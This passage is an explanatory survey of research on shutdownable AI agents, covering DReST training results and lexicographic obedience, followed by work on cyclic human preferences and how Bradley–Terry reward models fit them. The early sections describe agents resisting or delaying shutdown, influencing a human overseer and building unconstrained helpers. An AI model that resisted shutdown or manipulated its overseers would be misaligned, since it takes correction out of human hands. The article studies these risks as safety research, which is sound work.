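In one of the test games, the agent can reach a coin worth 2 before it shuts down, or press a button that delays the shutdown and reach a coin worth 4. If it always presses the button and takes the coin worth 4, it has a Usefulness of 1 and a Neutrality of 0. If it presses the button half the time and always takes the best coin within reach, it scores 1 on both.

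In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) first showed that simple agents could learn this behavior in a small grid. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) then tested whether neural networks could carry it over to grids they hadn't seen. They trained agents on 976 grids with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 new ones. For comparison, they trained other agents with an ordinary reward for collecting coins.

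In a June 2026 update of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, the team also fine-tuned two language models on 2,048 written problems. Each problem had a better and a worse option for a short run, and a better and a worse option for a long run. They then tested the models on 500 problems about different kinds of task.

| Agent | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.000 | 0.667 |
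| PPO, DReST | 0.747 | 0.742 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.000 | 0.635 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.769 | 0.742 |
| Qwen3-8B, before DReST | 0.009 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-8B, after DReST | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before DReST | 0.709 | 0.944 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after DReST | 0.999 | 1.000 |

In grids not used for training, the DReST agents were more useful than the ordinary ones, which surprised Cullen and colleagues. The ordinary agents had done better on the training grids, so the team suspects that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from memorizing those grids.

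High Neutrality shows that a model varies its choice of run length, but the safety argument also requires the model to refuse to give up anything for a longer run when the outcome is uncertain. In an early test with a smaller Llama model, DReST training cut the rate at which the model chose to influence a human overseer from 91% to 47%. But random choice would give a rate of about 50%, so the model might simply have become more random.

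The June update has a better test. In 500 new problems, the model had an option that made a longer run more likely. Choosing this option raised its average score but lowered its score at each length, as resisting did in the paperclip example. With training, Qwen's average probability of choosing it fell from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's from 0.42 to 0.23. Both ended well below one half, so randomness alone can't explain the change. Before training, this option was Qwen's most likely choice in 59% of the problems and Llama's in 53%. Afterwards, those figures were about 1% and 0%.

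These results only partly support the theory, under which the agent never pays. A model with a 30% chance of paying will pay about 30% of the time if its answers are sampled from its probabilities, but hardly ever if it always gives its most likely answer. When paying improved the score at every length, Qwen favored it, as it should, but Llama was still reluctant. Llama may have learned to avoid anything that affects shutdown instead of weighing the costs.

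### Putting obedience above every task

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) proposed a robot that tries to satisfy a person's preferences, which cover both the task and the shutdown instruction. This design doesn't need a preference gap between being on and being off. The incomplete preferences in the title belong to people who have to choose between answers they can't compare.

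They first suppose that the person's preferences about the task are independent of her preferences about whether the robot is on or off. The robot can then add a number for the task to a number for being on or off. But if the number for staying on is always higher, the robot has a reason to stay on even when the person says "shut down". The number for being on or off therefore has to depend on the instruction, so that shutting down is better if the person asks for it and staying on is better otherwise.

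Even then, a large enough task could outweigh the instruction. If obeying is worth 100 points and finishing a task is worth 150, the robot finishes the task. If obeying is worth a million points, a task worth more than a million still outweighs it. Benavoli and colleagues instead use a lexicographic order, in which the robot first compares its options by whether they obey the instruction and considers the task only when they tie. They suggest that a chatbot could rank its developer's instructions above its users' requests in the same way.

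Such an order can be complete and transitive, but it violates continuity. Let A be obeying and doing excellent work, B obeying and doing mediocre work, and C disobeying. B lies between A and C, so continuity requires some lottery between A and C that is exactly as good as B. No such lottery exists, because any chance of C, however small, makes the lottery worse than B. Khan and Lespérance's agent could use ordinary numbers because it had only a few goals and no lotteries.

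This design has a drawback when the robot is unsure what counts as obeying. If it sees a one-in-a-billion chance that its next step will interfere with an instruction, it must prefer any alternative with a lower chance, even one in which it gets no work done. A designer could tell it to ignore tiny risks, but would then have to decide how small a risk must be before the robot can ignore it.

The order also doesn't by itself stop the robot from trying to prevent the shutdown instruction. Shutting down when told to and carrying on when not told to are both obedient, so the two tie at the top level. The task then breaks the tie in favor of carrying on, because the robot gets more done if nobody tells it to stop. Thornley's requirements rule out such interference, so the designer would need to add something, such as a rule, ranked as high as obedience, against influencing the instruction.

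### What the safety costs

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objected that POST agents sacrifice too much performance. He compared them to someone who argues against paying taxes because the tax office will either jail him or not, and he is better off with the money in both cases. This argument ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Similarly, a POST agent does as well as it can at each trajectory length but ignores how its choices affect that length.

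In Thorstad's example, an agent has two steps to collect two coins and can get three more steps by pressing a button. An ordinary agent presses it and collects both coins. A POST agent presses it half the time, however much it would gain from the extra steps. If the shorter run is worth 2 points and the longer run 1,000, the POST agent averages 501 points and an ordinary agent gets 1,000, but the POST agent still has a perfect Usefulness score.

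Cullen and colleagues grant that the average number of coins is closer to what people normally mean by usefulness. They chose a different measure because an agent that scored well on that average would have to prefer longer runs and so might resist shutdown. Thornley adds that agents in the real world won't decide how long they run by tossing coins. They will act roughly like a person who is certain that nothing she does can change her chance of dying at any moment, but who can still work hard and plan ahead. Cullen and colleagues intend to test whether these agents are useful in the ordinary sense.

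This answers the complaint about tossing coins but not the complaint about lost opportunities. In the paperclip example, the POST agent made 1.2 paperclips on average when it could have made 1.8. That is a good result if making paperclips is a misguided goal. But suppose the agent is earning money for its user, a flat battery counts as a shutdown, and "resisting" only means plugging itself in. The user then loses a third of the expected earnings. Perhaps a designer could avoid some of these losses by making recharging part of the job, so that the agent values it at every length.

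Whether training agents to have incomplete preferences is worth the drawbacks depends on how likely they are to resist shutdown without it, and Thorstad thinks the theorems are little evidence about that. His dog would like to eat something unpleasant off the pavement but drops it when asked. An AI agent might likewise prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop. If it takes the request as evidence that carrying on would be harmful, it no longer prefers to keep running. If it also cares about respecting the request, it isn't indifferent to manipulating the shutdown button. Thornley's theorem doesn't imply that the agent would resist in either case.

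Thornley doesn't deny that such agents would be safe. He calls POST a third line of defense, in case developers fail both to give an agent the right goals and to make it reliably averse to resisting. Thorstad replies that an agent can fall short of perfect obedience and still care enough about people to stop when they warn it of a catastrophe. That seems right, but it only concerns how often the backup will be needed, and even a rarely needed backup may be worth having if its drawbacks are small. POST's drawbacks aren't small for tasks where a longer run is worth much more than a short one.

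### Would the gap survive further training?

An agent with incomplete preferences can avoid being exploited by sticking to a plan, so it doesn't have to complete its preferences. But it also has little reason to keep them incomplete, as Thornley acknowledged in the debate about coherence. Whether they stay incomplete therefore depends mostly on what its developers do next.

In the grid experiments, every agent that learned from an ordinary reward ended with a Neutrality of zero. If developers trained a POST agent further on tasks where longer runs earn more, it might likewise learn to prefer longer runs. Researchers could test this directly by giving a DReST agent more ordinary training and measuring its Neutrality again. Developers could instead keep using DReST throughout, but they would then have to repeat each task many times and hide the earlier choices from the agent.

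Thornley expects POST to be easier to instill than good values, because developers can observe exactly how long a run lasted and the rule is simple. Cullen and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis they have yet to test. If POST turns out to be as fragile as the goals it is supposed to back up, it will offer little protection when those goals fail.

An agent could also keep the gaps in its own preferences but build other agents without them. In a discussion of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, one of its authors conceded that POST alone doesn't prevent this. A POST agent would build helpers if doing so looked worthwhile at every trajectory length. He thought the danger was limited, because exact copies would share the original's preferences, while a capable helper with different preferences would probably need its own training. A POST agent also wouldn't give anything up to hide its actions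 in order to avoid an early shutdown, so people would have a good chance of noticing.

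## People whose choices contradict each other

Designers can decide which gaps to put in an AI agent's preferences, but they can't decide the preferences of the people whose answers they train it on. Suppose a rater says that answer A is better than B, that B is better than C, and that C is better than A. There are at least four possible explanations:

- Random error: she ranks the answers A, B, C, but misread one of them or clicked the wrong button.
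- A true cycle: she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and would say so again tomorrow.
- A change of mind or context: she had a ranking each time, but not always the same one. Perhaps she wanted a short answer in the morning and a thorough one in the afternoon.
- A forced choice: she can't rank C against A, and picked C only because the form made her pick something.

All four explanations fit the same three answers. (Pooling several people's answers can add cycles that no single person's answers contain.) Psychologists have argued for decades about how to tell the explanations apart, and much of the argument has been about five small gambles.

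### Tversky's gambles

Earlier experimenters had looked for cycles in people's preferences and found no significant ones. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, thought they had lacked a theory of where to look. His theory was that people ignore small differences on one attribute until the differences add up.

Suppose an employer cares more about intelligence than experience. He knows that test scores are unreliable, so he ignores differences of three IQ points or less. Ann has an IQ of 120 and six years' experience, Bob has 123 and four years, and Carol has 126 and two years. The employer prefers Ann to Bob and Bob to Carol, because in each pair the scores are too close to matter and the first candidate has more experience. But he prefers Carol to Ann, because Carol's score is six points higher. Tversky called a rule of this kind a lexicographic semiorder.

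He designed five gambles that might lead people to use such a rule:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card gave a gamble's prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. The discs of neighboring gambles looked much alike, so Tversky expected some people to choose between neighbors by the prize, but between a and e, whose discs differed most, by the chance of winning.

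He first tested 18 Harvard students and kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern. They had chosen the larger prize in at least three of the four neighboring pairs, and e over a. Over five weeks, these eight chose between the gambles in each pair 20 times, with other gambles mixed in so that they wouldn't remember their earlier answers.

One student chose gamble a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose a over e only 15% of the time. Six of the eight students made majority choices that broke transitivity, and the violations were significant for five by Tversky's test. Another student explained that he took the bigger prize when the chances were close and the better chance when they were far apart. He didn't think this would make his choices intransitive, though he wasn't sure.

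Tversky wanted to find out whether anyone would reliably choose in cycles, so it was reasonable to select the students. But because he selected them, the result of six out of eight is weak evidence of how common cycles are. Cycles also depend on the spacing of the gambles. In a new group of 36 students, 13 met the selection criterion with these gambles, but only six did when Tversky made the steps between the chances larger.

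People can also have cyclic preferences without ignoring anything. Tversky considered people who compare two options on one attribute at a time, decide how much each difference matters, and add up the results. He proved that with three or more attributes, this method guarantees transitivity only if the importance of a difference is proportional to its size.

The three flats from earlier show how it can fail. Their rankings were A-B-C on rent, B-C-A on quiet and C-A-B on distance from work. Suppose being one place ahead counts for 1 and two places ahead counts for 4. B is one place behind A on rent and on distance but two places ahead on quiet, so B beats A by 4 to 2. By the same method, C beats B and A beats C. Although the woman has used all three rankings in every comparison, her preferences form a cycle, which runs the opposite way from the one majority vote produces.

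Sometimes a person has a good reason for choosing in a cycle. Suppose three investments each have three equally likely returns: 2, 4 or 9 for A, 1, 6 or 8 for B, and 3, 5 or 7 for C. A has a 5/9 chance of doing better than B, B has a 5/9 chance of doing better than C, and C has a 5/9 chance of doing better than A. A manager who gets a bonus for beating the alternative should therefore choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Butler et al. (2016) point out in *Predictably intransitive preferences* that businesses do use such incentives. John Broome could reply that "A with a bonus for beating B" is a different option from "A with a bonus for beating C". But someone who sees only which investments the manager picks will see a cycle.

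### Two ways to test transitivity when answers vary

Tversky's students didn't always give the same answer to the same question, so he counted a student as preferring one gamble to another if she chose it more than half the time. Transitivity then becomes weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that someone who chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, also chooses A over C at least half the time. Anyone who has a fixed ranking and follows it more than half the time for every pair meets this condition.

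*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) shows that a person's majority choices can form a cycle even if her preferences are always transitive. In its example, a student meets his adviser every Monday, Wednesday and Friday and offers her a choice of two meeting places. Out of 30 offers for each pair, she picks the alumni center over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni center 20 times. She always picks the place closer to where she has just taught, and she teaches in a different building each day. Her ranking is transitive on any given day, but it changes from day to day, so her majority choices form a cycle.

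Regenwetter and colleagues therefore proposed a different test. In their mixture model, a person may have a different ranking each time she chooses, but every one of these rankings is transitive. The probability that she chooses A over B, written P(A,B), is the total probability of the rankings that put A above B. These probabilities must satisfy the triangle inequality,

P(A,B) + P(B,C) − P(A,C) ≤ 1,

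for any three options in any order. To see why, suppose another adviser prefers A to B on 90% of days and B to C on 90% of days. He must have both preferences on at least 80% of days, and on each of those days he must also prefer A to C. If he chooses A over C only 70% of the time, no mixture of transitive rankings can explain his choices.

| | A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak stochastic transitivity | Triangle inequality |
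|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser who picks the closest place | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | Fails | Passes, with a sum of 1 |
| The other adviser | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | Passes | Fails, with a sum of 1.1 |

Neither test settles whether an adviser's preferences are transitive. The adviser who seems to pick the closest place would produce the same percentages if she had a true cycle and made a mistake one time in three. The other adviser might always rank the places in the order A, B, C and make mistakes in 10%, 10% and 30% of his choices.

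The student could learn more by offering her all three pairs on the same day. If she always picks the closest place, her three answers will never form a cycle. If her true preferences form a cycle and she gets each answer wrong a third of the time, independently of the others, her answers will form a cycle on a third of days. These are the 8/27 of days when she makes no mistakes and the 1/27 when she gets all three wrong, which reverses the cycle.

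Using more options also makes the tests stricter. In *Choose for others as you would choose for yourself?*, Cavagnaro, Yang and Regenwetter (2024) calculated that with three options, two thirds of all possible combinations of choice probabilities fit the mixture model, and three quarters fit weak stochastic transitivity. With two sets of five options, those figures fall to 0.25% and 1.4%, so passing is much stronger evidence of transitive preferences. Researchers now also use both tests on language models, as in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*.

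### What the later tests found

In 1985, Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne found a mistake in Tversky's statistics. When they corrected it, only one of his eight students significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity. Regenwetter and colleagues later tested the same data against the triangle inequality, and again only one student violated it significantly. Tversky had picked these eight from a group of 18, and a test with a 5% false alarm rate would produce about one failure among 18 people by chance.

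The student who chose a over e only 15% of the time passed this test. Their choices broke the triangle inequality for six sets of three gambles, but by at most 0.15, which could easily happen by chance with only 20 choices per pair.

Regenwetter and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 18 University of Illinois students, whom they did not preselect. They adjusted the prizes for inflation and added two new sets of gambles, one for cash and one for non-cash prizes such as coffees and film rentals. Two of the 54 tests showed significant violations, about as many as the two or three expected by chance. But both came from the same student, so that student's preferences may well have been truly cyclic.

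The researchers drew 1,000 sets of choice probabilities at random from those that no mixture of transitive preferences can explain, and estimated that their test would detect about 77% of these violations. The test may be less sensitive to the milder violations that real people are likely to show. The researchers acknowledged that a mixture including intransitive preferences might explain the data as well.

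They also warned against judging people by how many cycles their answers contain. Suppose a rater compares every pair of numbers from 0 to 101 and always picks the larger one, except for one mistake. If she picks 0 over 2, her answers contain one cycle of three numbers. If she instead picks 0 over 101, they contain 100 such cycles, one for each number in between. A developer who removed raters with many cycles could therefore remove someone who made a single mistake.

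Ranyard and Taylor report in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences* that early replications of Tversky's gambling experiment supported his findings, but more recent research cast doubt on the evidence for intransitive preferences. Preferences can also be unstable without being intransitive. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* describes this pattern in people with damage to part of the front of the brain.

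Response times provide some of the best evidence that true cycles exist. People usually choose more quickly and more consistently when they have a strong preference. If a cycle results from mistakes, at least one of the choices in it should therefore usually be slow. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, examined two existing sets of data on choices between lotteries:

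| | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Possible cycles in which a participant's choices broke weak stochastic transitivity, on average | 21% | 15% |
| Share of those in which every choice was faster than the participant's median | 54% | 90% |

Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in *Commentary: "Neural signatures of intransitive preferences"*, had criticized the original analysis of the second dataset for classifying people with an index not based on any model of choice. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues didn't rely on that index.

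Fast choices alone don't rule out a change of context, since the adviser who picks the closest place could decide quickly every day. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also developed a stricter method, which uses response times and choice frequencies to infer the preference behind each pair. They showed that no combination of random error and changing transitive preferences can explain a cycle found this way, and they still found a substantial number of cycles. The result depends on the link between speed and strength of preference, but that link is well established.

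Regenwetter's results don't contradict this finding, because someone whose preferences truly form a cycle can still pass the triangle inequality if they often make mistakes. Most of the cycles that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found involved small trade-offs that people wouldn't accept on a larger scale. For example, people repeatedly gave up a little money for a slightly better chance of winning, but then gave up a much better chance of winning for a lot more money. This is the reverse of Tversky's cycle, but it also comes from treating several small steps differently from one large step.

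### Forcing a choice between options that someone can't rank

Neither Tversky's students nor those in the replication had the option of saying that they had no preference. Regenwetter and colleagues thought this unrealistic for gambles that involve difficult trade-offs and recommended letting people give a third answer.

Benavoli and colleagues examined what an AI system would infer from such forced choices. They imagined a rational person who judges options by two utility functions and has no settled way of weighing them. If she has to choose, she picks a weight on the spot and chooses the option with the higher weighted sum of the two utilities. The weight varies from one choice to the next but is usually near some typical value.

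Suppose that a rater judges chatbot answers by how thorough and how clear they are. Answer X beats answer Y by 3 points on thoroughness but loses by 2 points on clarity. If she gives thoroughness a weight of w, and clarity the remaining 1 − w, X's overall lead is

3w − 2(1 − w) = 5w − 2,

so she chooses X whenever w is above 0.4. Benavoli and colleagues derived an approximate formula for how often this happens:

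P(X over Y) ≈ Φ( (tD₁ + (1 − t)D₂) / (τ|D₁ − D₂|) ).

Here D₁ and D₂ are how far X leads on each of the two scales, t is the average weight on the first scale, τ is roughly how much the weight varies, and Φ converts the fraction into a probability using the normal curve. If t is 0.5 and τ is 0.1, the fraction is 0.5/0.5 = 1, and she chooses X about 84% of the time.

A standard model of noisy choice has the same form, with one utility for each option plus random error. A system using that model would infer that she thinks X is better and makes a mistake 16% of the time. But she made no mistakes, because each choice followed from the weight she was using.

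Another pair of answers can help show whether her choices vary because her weights change or because of random error. Suppose X beats Z by half a point on both scales. With equal weights, X's overall lead is half a point, the same as its lead over Y. If only her weights change, she chooses X over Z every time, because X wins at any weight. If random error of a constant size explained her choices, she would choose X equally often in both pairs. The triangle inequality can't be used to tell these explanations apart, because every weight produces a transitive ranking, so her long-run choices are a mixture of transitive rankings.

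This matters when an AI system has to choose between acting and letting a person decide. If the system is certain what she wants and believes that she sometimes chooses wrongly, it will expect that letting her decide can only make the result worse. In 1,000 simulations by Benavoli and colleagues, a system that kept only its best estimate of her utility function never let her decide. So if a rational person is forced to choose between options she is ambivalent about, a system can mistake her ambivalence for error and overrule her. A system that is uncertain about her utility function may still let her decide.

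If the rater could say "I can't compare these", she would say it about X and Y every time, and the system would learn that neither answer was better in every respect she cared about. In one of Benavoli and colleagues' examples, a model learned from 100 choices how each of a person's two hidden utility functions ordered the options. The person could select more than one option in each choice.

Benavoli and colleagues go too far when they call current methods of collecting preferences "flawed from the start" for forcing people to choose. Forced choices cause no trouble when one answer is clearly better, and the rater's 84% shows that she usually leans towards X, which she couldn't express by saying only that she can't compare the answers. A developer could let her say so and then ask which answer she would pick if she had to.

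The wording of the extra answer matters too. In a survey for *Transitivity Violations Undermine Rating Scales in Motivation Research*, 94 students compared motives in pairs and could answer "equally important" if they really couldn't decide. About 60% of them gave no intransitive answers, and on average 4% of each student's sets of three comparisons were intransitive, compared with about 52% for random answers. But "equally important" could mean that a student was indifferent or that she couldn't rank the two motives. People may also say they can't compare two options because the options are too similar to tell apart.

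### What a model should learn from contradictory answers

If a rater sees each pair only once, a developer can rarely tell which explanation is right. Repeating some questions shows how much her answers vary, but not why. Adamo and Coricelli, in *Deliberate Stochastic Choice*, found that people often choose differently even when offered the same options again immediately, and linked this to deliberate variation.

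When people's choices contradict each other because of random error, a model should average the errors out. If a rater picks the better answer 75% of the time and her mistakes are independent, the majority of five answers is wrong only about 10% of the time. The remaining errors may not matter much. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier research as showing that people's intransitive choices are concentrated among options of nearly equal value, where picking the wrong one loses little value.

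Averaging someone's choices is a mistake when the context has changed between them. The adviser's majority choices predict only two thirds of her decisions, but a model that takes the day into account can predict them all. Cavagnaro and colleagues asked 20 people to choose gambles for themselves, for a friend and for a stranger. Nearly everyone's choices were consistent with transitive preferences in all three cases, but very few people appeared to have the same ranking each time. An assistant that buys presents should therefore not assume that its user wants the same things for a friend as for herself.

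To predict the choices of someone whose preferences form a true cycle, a model needs to represent the cycle. It can do this by giving a number to each pair of options instead of to each option. The number is positive if she prefers the first option in the pair and negative if she prefers the second. *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models Robust to Nontransitive Preferences* (2024) uses functions of this kind to model consumers and finds that the evidence supports them over models that assume transitivity.

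An assistant that acts for such a person faces a harder problem. Tversky described a man who starts with a basic car for $2,089 and adds power steering, a radio, power brakes and so on, because each costs little compared with the car. The total reaches $2,593, and he then decides he would rather have the basic car. An assistant would buy him the expensive car if it learned only from his choices to add each extra, and the basic one if it learned only from his last comparison.

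The assistant could show him the cycle and ask what he wants. Most of Tversky's participants said that people's preferences should be transitive, and he cited evidence that people tend to revise their choices when they see the inconsistency. But Tversky doubted that such cycles were necessarily irrational, because ignoring small differences saves effort and usually gives good results. If the man still holds all his preferences after seeing the cycle, the assistant has no ranking to follow and should let him choose the car.

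An AI agent should also leave the decision to a person who can't rank the options, unless she has said she doesn't mind which one it picks. A developer can train a model to do this only by letting raters say that they can't compare two answers, and by keeping those responses in the training data instead of discarding them or counting them as ties.

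## A reward model fitted to preferences that cycle

Developers usually fit one reward model to all their raters' answers, regardless of why those answers contradict each other. The model's scores form an order even when the raters' majority preferences form a cycle. The formula that links scores to choices determines what happens to the cycle.

### The Bradley–Terry formula

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a set of reward models and the 40 million comparisons collected for them, calls the Bradley–Terry model the dominant choice in open work on reward modelling. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952:

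P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

Here r(A) is the reward for answer A, and exp(x) means e to the power x. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) sets out assumptions that lead to this formula: each rater misjudges both answers a little and picks the one that looks better to her, and the difference between her two errors follows the bell-shaped logistic distribution.

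The odds of A over B are the chance that a rater picks A divided by the chance that she picks B. Under the formula, they equal exp(r(A) − r(B)). Going round a loop from A to B to C and back to A, the odds multiply to

exp(r(A) − r(B)) × exp(r(B) − r(C)) × exp(r(C) − r(A)) = exp(0) = 1.

Each score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the scores always cancel and the three odds multiply to 1. In a cycle, all three odds are above 1, so their product is also above 1. The formula therefore rules out cycles.

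The loop condition also rules out some transitive preferences. If raters favor A over B by two to one, and B over C by two to one, they must favor A over C by four to one for any scores to fit exactly. If they favor A over C by only three to one, the majority preferences are still transitive, but no scores fit the odds exactly. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proved that the loop condition is also sufficient. If the odds multiply to 1 around every loop, and the comparisons link all the options, then some set of scores reproduces all the probabilities.

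If three equal groups of raters hold the earlier rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, every majority is two to one. The odds are therefore 2 in each comparison, and their product is 8.

Training picks the scores with the lowest average loss, where the loss on a comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. In this example the best scores are all equal. Raising A's score might improve the predictions for A against B, but it would worsen those for A against C by more. The model therefore predicts one half for every pair, and its loss is −ln(1/2) = 0.693. A model that could give each pair its own probability would predict two thirds, and its loss would be

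−(2/3) ln(2/3) − (1/3) ln(1/3) = 0.637.

The difference of 0.057 is larger than it sounds, because someone who ignored the data and tossed a coin would also score 0.693. The reward model has learned nothing from these raters, and it gives the three answers equal rewards, just as it would if the raters found them equally good.

More labels don't help, because the loss stays at 0.693 however many raters answer. A model that can distinguish more answers doesn't help either. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits the avoidable loss into two parts. One comes from answers that the model can't distinguish, and the other from preferences that no scores can fit. Suppose A and C cite a source, B doesn't, and the model detects no other difference between them. It has to give A and C the same score, so it can't detect the cycle. Once it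 can distinguish all three, the first part of the loss disappears, but the second part replaces it.

In experiments with ratings of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total loss was often lowest when the model used a moderate number of features. But extra features can't raise the lowest loss a reward model could reach, because the model doesn't have to use them. When the loss rose with more features, the fitting process was presumably the cause.

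Replacing Bradley–Terry with another scoring formula would not let a reward model fit a cycle. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) did not require scores to give correct probabilities, only that the answer most raters prefer in each pair get the higher score. They proved that, if no pair is exactly tied, such scores exist if and only if the majority preferences contain no Condorcet cycle.

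They also proved that it is enough to check sets of three for cycles. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one.

### What the scores mean when raters disagree

When there is no cycle, some set of scores agrees with every majority, but Bradley–Terry training may not find it. If raters compare every pair equally often, the best-fitting scores make each answer's predicted share of wins equal its actual share. An answer with a higher score has a better predicted chance against every rival, and so a higher predicted share, which means the scores rank answers by their actual share of wins.

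This is the Borda count, a voting rule. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that standard preference learning follows this rule whenever the choices depend on something the model can't see, such as who the rater is. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs of answers drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give any score to any answer.

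*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates the Borda count with five people and three colors. Three of the people rank the colors blue, red, green, and the other two rank them red, green, blue.

| | Wins against red | Wins against blue | Wins against green | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 40% | 100% | 70% |
| Blue | 60% | – | 60% | 60% |
| Green | 0% | 40% | – | 20% |

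Most people like blue best, so it beats both of the others and there is no cycle. A reward model fitted to these comparisons still ranks red first. Red may be the better choice, since nobody ranks it last and two people rank blue last. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that the Borda count's tendency to favor compromises may be one reason some chatbots feel like "the safe average".

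The influence of green, which nobody ranks first, is harder to defend. Without green, blue would beat red by three to two. A reward model's ranking of two answers can likewise depend on which other answers the developer happened to include. Near-copies of one answer can have this effect, though *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) reports a way to weight the comparisons that prevents it.

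Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can also exploit the rule. If the three who like blue best pretended to rank green above red, red's average would fall to 40%, green's would rise to 50%, and blue would win with 60%.

Real reward models can't give every possible combination of scores to a set of answers, which causes further problems. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) studies rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features. The fitted reward can contradict consistent majority preferences even when raters compare all pairs equally often, and it can rank one answer below another even if every rater prefers the first.

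In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), the five researchers who proved the theorem on Condorcet cycles, defend RLHF against the charge that it ignores majorities. They argue that it respects them under mild assumptions. According to Dong and colleagues, the main assumption is that a single rater labels each pair. This helps because, if the labels contain no cycle, training can match all of them by pushing the scores further and further apart in the right order. But the "majority" on each pair is then one person, and another rater might have answered differently.

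Besides cycles, a single score hides how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose these users make up 80% of the total and lose one point each from seeing the information, while the other 20% gain ten points each. Including the information produces an average gain of 1.2 points, but four out of five users would choose the answer without it. A preference model that allowed cycles would also favor leaving it out, because the comparisons don't show how much each person cares. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves that comparisons alone can't guarantee the best average result, even if each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly.

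### Splitting comparisons into an order and a cycle

A developer can measure how much of the data a ranking fails to fit before trusting it. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) introduced a method for this, now called HodgeRank. It starts with a number for each pair of options, such as the log odds, that is positive if raters favor the first and negative if they favor the second. It then uses least squares to find a score for each option, so that the differences between scores are as close as possible to these numbers. Pairs with more comparisons get more weight. The score differences are the part of the data that fits a ranking, and the rest is cyclic.

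Xing gives an example where the split matters. Answer A is truly the best, B is second and C is last, but raters have limited attention and some differences are hard to notice. With one choice of numbers, about 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C. The majority prefers the better answer in every pair, but the loop condition fails because raters notice B's lead over C much more readily than A's lead over either.

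| Pair | Log odds in the data | Part that fits an order | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.40 | −0.27 | 0.67 |
| B over C | 2.00 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| C over A | −0.40 | −1.07 | 0.67 |

The log odds add up to 2 around the loop, but scores can fit them exactly only if they add up to 0, so the method subtracts a third of the excess from each pair. The adjusted log odds exactly match scores of 0 for C, 1.07 for A and 1.33 for B. This ranks B above A, although most raters prefer A to B. The Bradley–Terry fit also wrongly ranks B above A. So does the Borda count, because B wins 64% of its comparisons on average and A only 60%.

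The squares of the two parts add up to the squares of the original numbers, so we can calculate what share of the data is cyclic. That share is 31% here and was 100% for the three groups of raters. Xing also showed that when preferences are weak, the loss from using scores is about one eighth of the average squared cyclic part. For the three groups, this gives 0.060, close to the true 0.057.

Jiang and colleagues call the size of the cyclic part a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. It can also show where a ranking is unreliable. Suppose the preferences of many food lovers form one cycle among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, and another among caviar, foie gras and truffles. If nearly all of them prefer anything in the second group to anything in the first, the ranking reliably places the second group above the first, but its order within each group is unreliable. When some pairs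 are missing from the data, every set of three may be consistent while a longer loop is not, and the method separates out such loops.

As Jiang and colleagues stress, a large cyclic part doesn't show that raters made mistakes.

### How often majorities cycle

Liu and colleagues proved that cycles become almost certain as the number of answers grows. They assume at least three raters, each with a strict ranking of all the answers, drawn independently from what they call a Luce model. In this model every answer has a weight. A rater picks her first choice with a probability proportional to its weight, then picks her second from the rest in the same way, and so on. If all weights lie between two fixed positive limits, the chance of at least one Condorcet cycle among n answers is at least

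1 − c₁ exp(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants.

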